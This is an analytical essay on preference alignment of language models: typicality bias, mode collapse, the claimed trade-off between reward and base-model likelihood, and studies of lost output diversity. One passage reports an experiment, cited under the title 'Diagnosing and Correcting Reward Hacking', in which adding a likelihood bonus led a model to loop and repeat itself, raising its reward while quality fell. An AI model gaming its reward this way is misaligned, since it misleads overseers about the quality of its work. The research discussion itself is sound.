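If raters do have a typicality bias, a model that learns from their ratings should become more predictable. Zhang and colleagues derive this from the formula for the ideal aligned model:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing r(y) with usefulness, bias and noise splits the exponential into three factors:

exp(r(y)/β) = exp(u(y)/β) × exp(α log p(y)/β) × exp(ε/β)

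The last factor is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. The middle factor equals p(y) raised to the power α/β, because exp(a log p) is p to the power a. The formula already contains one p(y), so combining the two gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Now take a set of answers that are equally useful. The usefulness factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior raised to the power 1 + α/β. With no bias the power is 1, and these answers keep exactly the proportions they had in the base model, however weak the penalty is. With any positive bias, the power is above 1 and the likelier answers gain at the expense of the others.

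Suppose the base model produces four equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities and dividing by the sum of the squares, 0.30, gives 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. The most common joke was four times as likely as the rarest and is now 16 times as likely. The average surprisal under the base model falls from 1.28 to 1.14 nats per joke, although the jokes are no better. At a power of 10, the most common joke would appear 95% of the time.

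The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature, except that it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens. In the extreme case, the model always gives the most likely of the equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore see typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, though *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the loss of diversity also depends on the composition of the training data.

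The regression can produce a positive α even if raters have no bias toward typical text. If raters care only about clarity, and likelier answers are clearer on average, α will still be positive. But two equally clear jokes would get equal rewards, and training would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Training favors the likelier of two equally good answers only if raters respond to typicality itself.

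### Why the fitted weight does not fit the formula

If the estimate of 0.57 were put directly into the exponent, with β at 0.1 (one of the values Chen and colleagues consider), the power would be 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7. The most common of the four jokes would then have a probability of 0.87.

That calculation takes the effect the regression measured for average log-likelihood per token and applies it to the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For an answer of T tokens, the average is log p(y) divided by T, so the weight on the whole log-likelihood is 0.57/T. HelpSteer responses average about 500 characters, or roughly 125 tokens, so the weight becomes 0.0046 and the power becomes 1.05. This would leave the four jokes at 0.41, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, almost unchanged.

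However, a power of 1.05 may not be negligible for long answers. If the average log-probabilities of two 125-token answers differ by one standard deviation, about 0.6 nats per token, their totals differ by about 77 nats. The base model already gives one answer a far higher probability than the other, and the bias would multiply those odds by about 33. The power also depends on length, so a single sharpening rule doesn't apply to answers of different lengths.

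The choice of reference model creates a second mismatch. The derivation assumes that the model whose likelihoods appeal to raters is also the model that training penalises departures from. If the reference model has already gone through fine-tuning and assigns probability m(y), the result is instead

q(y) ∝ m(y) × p(y)^(α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

This still shifts the aligned model towards text that the base model finds likely. But it doesn't simply sharpen the model's earlier distribution, and if m and p favour different answers, it could make the outputs more varied for a while.

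Training usually relies on a reward model rather than directly on the raters, and the reward model may learn their bias too weakly or too strongly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly surface features of a response correlate with human choices and with reward-model choices, and warns that a reward model can amplify a modest pattern in its training data. So the derivation gives good reason to expect sharpening if raters are biased, but the HelpSteer estimate doesn't show how much sharpening to expect.

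### How large is the link?

The evidence indicates that raters prefer likelier text on average, but likelihood only weakly predicts their choice in any single pair. If the likelihood gaps in the HelpSteer pairs follow a bell curve, an odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation means that raters prefer the likelier response about 57% of the time, which is within the 54% to 62% range in the four other datasets. Under the same assumption, differences in likelihood account for about 4% of the variation in preference that the regression describes. The rest comes from other differences between the responses and from noise in the ratings.

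An edge of this size is useful over many comparisons but helps very little in choosing between two particular answers. If raters choose the likelier response 57% of the time, they will choose it in a majority of 100 independent pairs about nine times out of ten. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons could easily learn such a pattern.

Human preferences are noisy even when the difference in quality is clear. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, a user with average tastes chose a response with a perfect accuracy score over an otherwise similar one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. This figure excludes cases where the user rejected both. By comparison, the effect of likelihood is not unusually small, although an accuracy score at least measures something most users want.

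Likelihood is probably least informative when the choice between responses is close. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to 50 open-ended prompts and compared the average ratings with perplexity under 56 language models. The correlation dropped significantly among responses of similar rated quality and among those that raters disagreed about. Some of the first drop is expected, because a correlation weakens when one variable has less room to vary. Reward models and automatic judges also did worse on these responses, so the problem isn't unique to likelihood.

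The direction of the link also depends on what raters are looking for. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found that expressions with higher perplexity were more likely to be rated creative, though this relation was also loose. About a quarter of the 605 creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and the vast majority of the most novel expressions were not rated creative. Datasets of helpfulness ratings and creativity ratings could therefore show opposite links for the same texts, even if every rater judged carefully.

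## Why can reward rise as likelihood under the base model falls?

Human raters slightly prefer text that the base model finds likely, so a reward model that learns from their choices should do the same. Tan and colleagues found this among individual responses from an aligned Llama 2 model, where likelier responses tended to get higher rewards. But across large sets of responses, those with a higher average reward had a lower average likelihood under the base model, with a correlation of −0.93.

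Tan and colleagues, who presented this result at EMNLP 2024, argue that the trade-off follows mathematically from alignment, whatever the reward measures. If so, the average reward of an aligned model's text can rise only if the text becomes less likely under the base model.

### Why the two averages should have a fixed sum

The argument starts from the formula for the ideal aligned model. Taking logarithms gives

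log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Suppose the aligned model writes N outputs and each term is averaged over them. The average of log q(y) is minus the model's average surprise at its own outputs. As N grows, that surprise settles at the model's entropy, H, so

average log p(y) + average r(y)/β ≈ log Z − H

Both log Z and H are properties of the model and don't depend on which outputs were sampled, so the two averages on the left have a nearly fixed sum. This is Tan and colleagues' Proposition 1. They prove it with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that an average is far from its expected value. The probability that the sum differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log q(y) across outputs. For Transformers, they also prove a stronger bound that shrinks exponentially as N grows.

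In the earlier example of answers A, B and C, the least likely answer had the highest reward. Over many samples from the ideal aligned model, log p averages −1.39 and the reward averages 1.06, so their sum is −0.32. The right-hand side, log Z − H, is also 0.77 − 1.09 = −0.32. With 1,000 samples, the chance that the sum is off by 0.05 or more is at most 0.6%.

Tan and colleagues read the proposition as a linear trade-off. If the sum of average reward and β times average log-likelihood under the prior model can't change, a set of outputs whose average log-likelihood is 1 nat lower must have an average reward that is β higher. Since any pair of aligned and prior models defines an implicit reward, they extend the claim to models trained without an explicit one.

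### The experiments

Tan and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy problem with 1,000 objects in place of strings. They drew a random aligned distribution over the objects, then distorted it and added noise to make a prior. They defined the reward as the log ratio of the two and tuned the distortion so that more likely objects tended to have higher rewards. They assembled 1,000 sets of 100,000 objects, spread evenly over ten bands of average prior likelihood. Among the sets whose average surprise was close to the aligned distribution's entropy, average reward and average log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.92.

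For the main experiment they used a Llama 2 7B model that other researchers had aligned by reinforcement learning to be helpful, together with the prior and the reward model from its training. They picked 1,000 prompts and generated two responses to each under every sampling scheme. The schemes combined five temperatures, from 0.5 to 1.5, with several rules for discarding tokens:

- top-k sampling, with k at 30 or 50;
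- nucleus sampling, with p at 0.90 or 0.95;
- η-sampling, which drops tokens below a probability threshold that depends on how uncertain the model is at that point;
- locally typical sampling, which keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the model's average surprise at that point.

The baseline was plain sampling. The paper reports 25 schemes and 50,000 responses, but six settings at five temperatures would make 30 schemes, even without the baseline.

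In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with a Mistral 7B model aligned by direct preference optimization (DPO), using the log ratio of the aligned model to the prior as the reward. (The appendix prints the ratio without the logarithm, but the formula it refers to has one.)

| Experiment | Across single outputs | Across averages of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Toy distribution | +0.43 | −0.92 |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | +0.38 | −0.93 |
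| Mistral 7B, DPO | positive | −0.97 |

The figures for single outputs are rank correlations, and those for averages are ordinary Pearson correlations, so only their signs are directly comparable.

In the Llama experiment, higher temperatures produced text with a lower average prior likelihood and a higher average reward. At a temperature of 1, every rule for discarding tokens produced more likely text with lower rewards than plain sampling did. Tan and colleagues conclude that developers can use the sampling scheme to choose how much likelihood to trade for reward.

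In one sentence of their results, Tan and colleagues report a lower average reward for nucleus sampling at 0.95 than at 0.90, which contradicts this trend. The 0.90 setting discards more of the unlikely tokens, so it should produce likelier text and a lower reward. They describe the comparison as what they expected, so they may have swapped the two settings. Their text gives no averages that would settle this.

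### Correcting the sampling schemes

Ordinary sampling schemes rescale the probabilities at every token, but the theory requires rescaling once, over whole strings. The averages in the Llama experiment were therefore not calculated directly from the generated responses.

*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) gives an example of how much this can matter. A model continues "The cat sat on" with two more tokens, and the sampler keeps the two most likely tokens at each step. The four possible continuations have a total probability of 0.26 under the model, and "a fence" accounts for 0.01 of that. Rescaling the four probabilities once, so that they sum to 1, gives "a fence" about 0.04. Rescaling at each step instead gives it 0.125, more than three times as much.

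To correct for this, Tan and colleagues resampled the 2,000 responses from each scheme. They drew responses at random and accepted or rejected each according to the weight it should have under whole-string rescaling, repeating the previous response after a rejection. They made 2,000 resampled sets per scheme, each with 200,000 draws. Each set gave one pair of averages, and the correlation of −0.93 was calculated from all 50,000 pairs.

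Tan and colleagues also report that ordinary token-by-token schemes come close enough to the corrected ones to control the trade-off in practice. Kempton and Burrell measured how much the two kinds of rescaling differ in the probability they give to randomly chosen strings from Llama 2 7B. The difference was large for top-k and temperature sampling and much smaller for nucleus sampling. Two schemes can assign different probabilities to individual strings and still have similar average rewards, so this result doesn't refute Tan and colleagues. But it makes their approximation least secure for temperature, the setting they varied most.

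The correction also favours some lengths over others. Under a rule that discards tokens, the response's weight is multiplied at each token by the share of probability that the rule kept there. If that share is 96% at every step, 100 extra tokens reduce the weight to 1.7% of what it would be without them. At temperatures above 1, each extra token instead raises the weight. The correction therefore tends to select longer responses at high temperatures and shorter ones at low temperatures. Tan and colleagues don't report response lengths, but they use the log-likelihood of the whole response, not the average per token, so length alone could account for much of the fall in likelihood as the temperature rises.

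### How a correlation can change sign

A positive correlation among single outputs and a negative one among averages is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship at one level of analysis disappears or reverses at another. Imagine three sampling schemes that each produce just two responses, equally often:

| Scheme | Likelier response (log p, reward) | Less likely response (log p, reward) | Average (log p, reward) |
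|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | −50, 3.0 | −150, −1.0 | −100, 1.0 |
| Medium | −60, 3.2 | −160, −0.8 | −110, 1.2 |
| Hot | −70, 3.4 | −170, −0.6 | −120, 1.4 |

Within every scheme, the likelier response has a reward 4 points higher, and the correlation between log-likelihood and reward across all six responses is +0.97. But each step to a hotter scheme lowers the average log-likelihood by 10 and raises the average reward by 0.2, so the correlation between these averages across the three schemes is exactly −1. At a β of 0.02, the three schemes also have the same sum, −50.

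Both calculations use the same responses. Averaging shrinks the large differences within each scheme, more so for larger sets, and leaves the small differences between schemes. Pooling the averages of random sets from each of the three schemes gives a correlation of +0.75 for sets of 10 responses, −0.13 for sets of 100 and −0.98 for sets of 10,000. A strong corpus-level correlation can therefore occur even when the differences between schemes are tiny compared with those between single responses.

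### The precedent in translation

Tan and colleagues took the idea from research on translation. A good translation should preserve the original's meaning (accuracy) and read naturally in the new language (fluency). Some researchers thought these aims conflict, while others found that human ratings of the two rise and fall together. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) reconciled these views in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*. When they compared translations of the same sentence, accuracy usually fell as fluency rose. When they pooled translations of many sentences, the two were usually positively correlated.

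One of their examples is the sentence "I issued you a refund of the book". A German translation using the everyday verb for "gave" scored 25 out of 25 for fluency and 23 for accuracy. A translation using the exact verb for "issued", in a past tense used mostly in formal writing, scored 23 for fluency and 25 for accuracy.

The algebra behind their result closely resembles Proposition 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a translation y given the original sentence x is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y), where p(x|y) measures accuracy and p(y) measures fluency. Good translations of the same sentence all have nearly the same high p(y|x), so the sum of log p(x|y) and log p(y) is nearly constant across them, and one can rise only if the other falls.

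Lim and colleagues used a translation model to estimate these probabilities for three collections of human and machine translations. In every collection, the probabilities traded off among the translations of most source sentences, but their correlation was between +0.63 and +0.69 when all sentences were pooled. Human ratings, available for two of the collections, also traded off among the translations of most sentences. Their pooled correlation was +0.39 in one collection and −0.09 in the other, where many translations received full marks.

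But sentences with a strong trade-off in the model's probabilities did not tend to have a strong one in the human ratings; the correlation was close to zero. Lim and colleagues suggest that length is one reason for the gap between probabilities and ratings, since a longer sentence has a lower probability even when it is idiomatic. Length could also inflate the pooled correlations, because a long source sentence lowers both p(x|y) and p(y).

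Lim and colleagues found the positive relation by pooling single translations of different sentences, and Tan and colleagues' +0.38 comes from pooling single responses to different prompts, so it could reflect differences between prompts. If some prompts have short, standard answers that are both likely and well rewarded, the pooled correlation will be positive even if likelihood can't identify the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lim and colleagues argue that choosing between translations requires the correlation among translations of the same sentence. The equivalent here is the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which Tan and colleagues don't report, although 25 schemes with two responses each would give them 50 responses per prompt.

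### Why one model has no trade-off

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Tan and colleagues or a replication of their experiments. But working through the algebra reveals problems they don't discuss. The most basic is that Proposition 1 does not describe a trade-off within a single model.

As N grows, the average log p and the average reward each approach their expected values, which are −1.39 and 1.06 in the three-answer example. Their sum approaches a fixed value because both averages do. The average height and average weight of a large random sample of adults also have a nearly fixed sum, but this doesn't imply that taller people weigh less. A large sample from one model gives only one point on the plot, and showing a trade-off requires at least two.

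The averages of small samples scatter around that point, but averaging doesn't reverse the correlation between reward and likelihood. Averaging N independent draws divides both variances and the covariance by N, which leaves the correlation unchanged. If likelier responses tend to have higher rewards, sets of responses that happen to be likelier will also tend to have higher average rewards.

The proposition would still be informative if the sum were much more stable than its two parts. That is true in the three-answer example, where the standard deviations across single answers are 0.72 for log p, 0.79 for the reward and 0.12 for the sum. The likelier answers have lower rewards, so the variations mostly cancel. Reversing the rewards changes the standard deviations to 0.34, 0.44 and 0.77, which makes the sum the least stable of the three. The positive correlation across the Llama responses,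 taken at face value, puts them in this second category, where the proposition constrains the sum less tightly than ordinary averaging constrains each part.

In the toy experiment, the negative correlation comes from how Tan and colleagues assembled and selected the sets. The average log-likelihood of 100,000 independent draws varies only about 1/316 as much as the log-likelihood of single objects, so random sets would all have similar averages. They instead spread their sets over ten bands, then computed the correlation among sets whose average log q was close to its expected value. In the toy problem, log q equals log p plus the reward exactly, so among sets with nearly the same average log q, those with a higher average log p must have a lower average reward.

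They do report that such sets are far more probable than the rest, with medians that differ by a factor of about 10⁸⁴. But that factor comes from a difference of only 0.002 nats per object, accumulated over 100,000 objects.

### Twenty-five points, not 50,000

Since resampling within a scheme can't create the reversal, the −0.93 for Llama must come from differences between schemes. The 50,000 averages form about 25 clusters, one per scheme. The schemes aren't independent, because they share one model, the same prompts and five temperatures. They therefore provide weaker evidence than 25 independent points, for which a correlation of −0.93 would be convincing (95% confidence interval −0.97 to −0.85). The evidence amounts to a single trend in this model, in which sampling at higher temperatures gave less likely text that the reward model scored higher. Any two quantities that change steadily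 with temperature would show a similar correlation.

The clusters also look tighter than they should. All 200,000 draws come from the same 2,000 responses, so the uncertainty about a scheme's true average is about ten times as large as the scatter among the resampled averages suggests.

The proposition's most specific prediction is that, if the sum stayed fixed across schemes, the average reward would rise by β for every nat of likelihood lost. A correlation can't test this either, because a correlation of −0.93 is compatible with any negative slope. Comparing the slope with the β used in training would be a far better test, but Tan and colleagues report only correlations.

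### What happens when the temperature changes

There is little reason to expect that slope, because changing the temperature changes the constant. Proposition 1 applies to outputs drawn from the aligned model q. At any temperature other than 1, the outputs come from a different distribution, so their average surprise under q is no longer the entropy of q.

Tan and colleagues recognise that their argument needs the constant to stay the same, and they present the accept-reject step as the solution. But that step corrects the token-by-token version of a scheme towards its whole-string version, which is still the aligned model at a changed temperature or with some outputs removed. If the step did recover the original aligned model, every scheme would have the same two averages, and the plot would show a single point instead of a line.

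The trade-off can disappear, as it does for the three answers with the reversed rewards. The aligned model below satisfies the formula exactly, and the temperature applies to whole answers.

| Temperature | Average log p | Average reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.53 | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| 1 | −0.65 | 1.81 | 1.16 |
| 2 | −0.87 | 1.54 | 0.67 |

As the temperature rises, likelihood and reward fall together, and the sum falls by more than half.

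More generally, raising the temperature moves probability from answers that are likely under the aligned model to less likely ones, so the average reward can rise only if the less likely answers tend to have higher rewards. Under the ideal formula, however, log q is log p plus r/β minus a constant. If reward and log p are positively correlated, answers with higher rewards therefore also tend to be likelier under the aligned model, and raising the temperature lowers both the average reward and the average log p. Tan and colleagues give this positive correlation as the condition for Simpson's paradox, but if it holds within each prompt, it prevents changes in temperature from producing the paradox.

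The Llama results showed the opposite, so one of these conditions must have failed. Perhaps the correlation within prompts is strongly negative and the pooled +0.38 comes from differences between prompts. Training may have left the model far from the ideal formula, or the correction for whole-string sampling may have been too rough. The correlation within prompts would be easiest to check, and would also show whether prior likelihood helps in choosing between two answers to the same question.

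### A reward that already contains the likelihood

The strongest correlation, −0.97 for the DPO model, has an additional problem. Tan and colleagues correlate log p(y) with the implicit reward, log q(y) − log p(y), so log p(y) appears in both variables, with a minus sign in the reward.

Comparing students' improvement over a year with their starting scores creates the same difficulty. Students who started low are more likely to have scored below their true ability by chance, so they appear to improve more, even if teaching had no effect. If log q and log p were unrelated numbers with equal spread, the correlation between log q − log p and log p would be −0.71, even without any preference data.

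The shared term doesn't guarantee a negative correlation. The correlation is negative when, on average, log q changes by less than 1 nat for each nat of change in log p, and positive when it changes by more. The correlation of −0.97 therefore means that switching between sampling schemes changed the base model's log-likelihood more than the aligned model's. This calculation used no independent measure of quality. The Llama experiment is better evidence because its reward came from a separate model.

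### Reward is not the same as quality

Even if likelihood does trade off against reward, it may not trade off against quality. Tan and colleagues call the relation a probability-quality trade-off because researchers often use a reward model's score to represent quality, but no human rated the responses in their experiments. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) distinguishes a gold reward, which reflects users' preferences perfectly, from the proxy reward that developers have. The two differ because of annotation noise and randomness in training.

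When reward keeps rising as text becomes less likely under the base model, the text may be improving, or the reward model may be scoring unfamiliar text inaccurately. The distinction matters most at a temperature of 1.5, since high temperatures can make generated stories incoherent. Aligned models often stay coherent at higher temperatures than base models do because they concentrate their probability on fewer tokens. A small set of human ratings at each temperature would distinguish the two explanations.

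Researchers don't agree on which side of the trade-off represents quality. Kempton and Burrell follow an older convention in using average log-likelihood as a proxy for quality, though they acknowledge its flaws. Tan and colleagues credit their schemes with raising quality, but those schemes lower it by Kempton and Burrell's measure.

An experiment that trained a model to produce likelier text gives more direct evidence. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) added a bonus for likelihood under the reference model to the reward for following checkable instructions. Training raised the average log-likelihood per token from −1.50 to −0.68 (perplexity fell from about 4.5 to 2.0), while the score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, with its average response growing from 485 to 1,677 tokens and the share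 of distinct two-token sequences falling from 71% to 18%.

Quality did fall as likelihood rose in this experiment, but the cause was the looping familiar from unaligned models, not a fixed sum. The result also depends on whether likelihood is averaged per token or totalled over the whole response. The repetitive responses were much likelier per token than the originals. However, multiplying average length by average log-likelihood per token gives a rough total of −730 before training and −1,140 afterwards. The repetitive responses were therefore much less likely by the whole-response measure that Tan and colleagues used, which would show likelihood and quality falling together.

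## Does likelihood under the base model say anything about diversity?

Repetition within an answer lowers its surprise per token, as it did for the model whose responses grew to 1,677 tokens, but repetition across answers doesn't affect this measure. If a chatbot tells every user the same joke about coffee, the base model gives it the same likelihood each time.

Some researchers nevertheless take base-model likelihood as evidence about diversity, as *SAGE* does. A short identity shows how far such a reading can go.

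### Entropy plus distance

The aligned model's entropy is the average of −log q(y) over its outputs, and its KL divergence from the base model is the average of log q(y) − log p(y). Adding the two cancels log q(y) and leaves the base model's average surprise:

base model's average surprise = entropy of the aligned model + KL(aligned ‖ base)

The identity follows from definitions alone, so it holds for every prompt and every training method, including those without a KL penalty. The score is therefore the sum of a measure of diversity and a measure of distance, and the score alone doesn't determine either one.

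The four equally good coffee jokes from earlier have prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows five possible aligned models, with values in nats per joke.

| What the aligned model does | Average surprise | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the prior | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Always tells the first joke | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always tells the fourth joke | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
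| Tells the first 47.5% of the time and the third 52.5% | 1.28 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Tells all four equally often | 1.51 | 1.39 | 0.12 |

If low surprise counts as good, the model that always tells the first joke looks better than the one that copies the prior. The model that always tells the fourth joke looks the most diverse if high surprise counts as diversity. The model that tells only two jokes gets the same score as the prior, even though it never tells the other half of the jokes.

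The score sets an upper limit on diversity. The aligned model's entropy can't exceed the average surprise, because the KL divergence can't be negative. If the average is 0.92 nats, the aligned model is no more varied than one choosing among 2.5 equally likely jokes. A high average doesn't show that the outputs are diverse, though. The limit is also of little use for long answers. At 0.5 nats per token, a 125-token answer has a total surprise of 62.5 nats, which allows about 10²⁷ equally likely answers.

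Alignment can easily make outputs less diverse but more surprising under the base model. Suppose the base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and 60% of raters prefer the rarer one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rarer answer's reward is 0.41 higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal aligned model gives that answer 96% of the time. Entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.16 nats, while average surprise under the base model rises from 0.61 to 1.17 nats.

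In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so typicality bias is not the only possible cause of lost diversity. Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards entropy. In the example, the ideal model would then give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, as the raters would want. When they trained Llama 2 7B this way, its divergence from the reward model's preferences was 1.57, compared with 2.23 under the standard method.

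### Why a score for one output cannot detect repetition

The base model's average surprise scores each output separately, so it never compares one output with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a measure that compares them, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. In the four-joke example, the prior and the model that tells two jokes had the same average surprise, but this collision probability is 0.30 for the prior and 0.50 for the two-joke model. It is 1 for either model that always tells the same joke.

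Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of two models can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence between them. A divergence of 0.01 nats from the base model therefore limits the change to 0.1. But a divergence of 1 nat, which is only 0.01 nats per token in a 100-token answer, is enough for the bound to allow any change.

A base model can help detect repetition when given several answers together. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, put responses to the same prompt one after another in the base model's context and measured the surprisal of the last one given the others. A second copy of a joke is easy to predict after the first, so repetition lowers this surprisal. They averaged the result over random orderings of the responses.

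They compared conditional surprise with the ordinary likelihood of each response on McDiv, a collection of 6,002 sets of five responses written by crowd workers, with each set labeled as high or low diversity. The base model was Qwen2.5-3B. Across three writing tasks, the correlation with diversity was 0.14, −0.01 and 0.17 for individual likelihood, and 0.62, 0.43 and 0.40 for conditional surprise. This shows that a base model's probabilities are much more informative about diversity when the model scores the responses together. Because people wrote the responses, the test doesn't show how the measures behave on aligned text.

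Conditional surprise alone would count nonsense as highly diverse, because random characters remain unpredictable however many examples the model has seen. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply conditional surprise by a measure of the responses' individual likelihood. The combined score did better than either part on all three tasks, with correlations of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.52. However, they chose the formula after seeing these results, and a simpler comparison of the responses' meanings did better still, at 0.80, 0.68 and 0.75.

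Another of their tests helps explain why surprise can look like a measure of diversity. When the sets differed in sampling temperature, individual likelihood correlated with temperature at −0.73, −0.81 and −0.55. Raising a single model's temperature generally makes its outputs both more varied and more surprising, so surprise can serve as a proxy for diversity. When the comparison is between a base model and an aligned one, the model itself differs, and diversity and surprise can move in opposite directions.

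### Where post-training loses diversity

Several recent studies skip the proxy and measure diversity directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through three training routes:

- Think starts with fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models.
- Instruct continues from the fine-tuned Think model, using data from a wider range of sources and no reasoning traces.
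- RL-Zero skips fine-tuning on demonstrations and preferences and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The study covered 13 versions of the model and 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code and stories. Each version wrote 16 outputs per prompt. The researchers converted every output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

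| Route | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods and ended with similar levels of diversity, but they lost it at different stages. Think had little diversity left by the time DPO began. Instruct started from the already narrow Think model and regained some variety when it trained on broader data. The researchers attribute the difference to the data, but because Instruct started from a collapsed model, it is hard to separate the effect of the new data from that of retraining such a model.

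Diversity fell more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is a further problem for any measure based on token probabilities. The entropy in the identity treats each distinct string as a separate outcome, so a model that tells one joke in fifty wordings can have high entropy.

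Turning off the reasoning Think writes before its answer did not restore the diversity. All models used a temperature of 0.6, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower setting probably made the base model's outputs less varied than usual, so the figures probably understate the loss of diversity.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the narrowing token by token in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They used the branching factor, which is the exponential of a model's entropy per token. It equals the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks such as news writing, stories and exam questions.

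Alignment made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of 62 billion equally likely openings and the aligned model would have six.

The size of the gap depends on the task and the sampling scheme. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.28 for its aligned version. The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer, even when base models respond to strings of random characters, so a fair comparison has to measure both models at the same positions in the text.

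Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that already exist in the base model. To test this, they had the Llama 3 70B base model write the answers, with a small aligned model supplying a word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. These few words, mostly near the start, were enough to sharply reduce the base model's branching factor. An aligned answer might therefore have low likelihood under the base model in its first few tokens and high likelihood after that. Averaging log-likelihood over 300 tokens would hide the opening, where much of the variety disappeared.

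More than one stage of training lowers the branching factor. Using stories from OLMo 2, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on demonstrations reduced it by 42.3% in the 7B model and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In models from another project, fine-tuning on demonstrations lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2.17.

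Khoriaty and colleagues applied their combined score to the 7B OLMo 2 model, with ten responses per prompt. On 150 general instructions, the score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after training on demonstrations, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after reinforcement learning. They report that every decline they had planned to test was statistically significant, but their table gives a p-value of 1.0 for the step from demonstrations to DPO on these prompts. The same table shows a sizeable effect for that step, so either the p-value or the effect size is probably wrong. On a second set of prompts, the same step had a p-value of about 3 in a million.

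In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger base models wrote more diverse stories, while larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less diverse ones. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled eight features of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name, and the researchers measured diversity as the entropy of these labels. This measure ignores wording, so it wouldn't count fifty versions of the same joke as diverse, but it depends on the labelling model's choices.

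### Diversity among good answers

Some of the variety in a base model's outputs comes from mistakes. If half of the programs it writes crash in different ways, losing that half reduces variety but improves the output. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety only among outputs that are good enough to use.

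For code, they wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specified the form of the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical results on every input, even if their code differed. For stories, they used 100 prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs.

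The conclusion depended on whether the diversity measure took quality into account. The table compares base models with versions trained on preferences by DPO or reinforcement learning. Differences are measured in standard deviations, and positive values mean the preference-trained models were more diverse.

| Task | Diversity ignoring quality | Diversity taking quality into account |
|---|---|---|
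| Programs | −2.29 | +1.29 |
| Stories | −4.58 | +1.53 |

Both results can be true. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 run and 7 of those do different things. After preference training, 28 run and 14 of those do different things. A user now has twice as many distinct working programs, even though half the working programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in the code. Among valid programs alone, models trained on preferences repeated themselves more than models trained only on demonstrations, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they produced more distinct ones overall.

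The code result is stronger than the story result because it comes from running the programs rather than from one model's judgments of both quality and similarity. But it is also flawed, because the formula for pairs of programs, as printed, counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken ones otherwise would score about 0.5, the same as a model that split its outputs evenly between two working programs.

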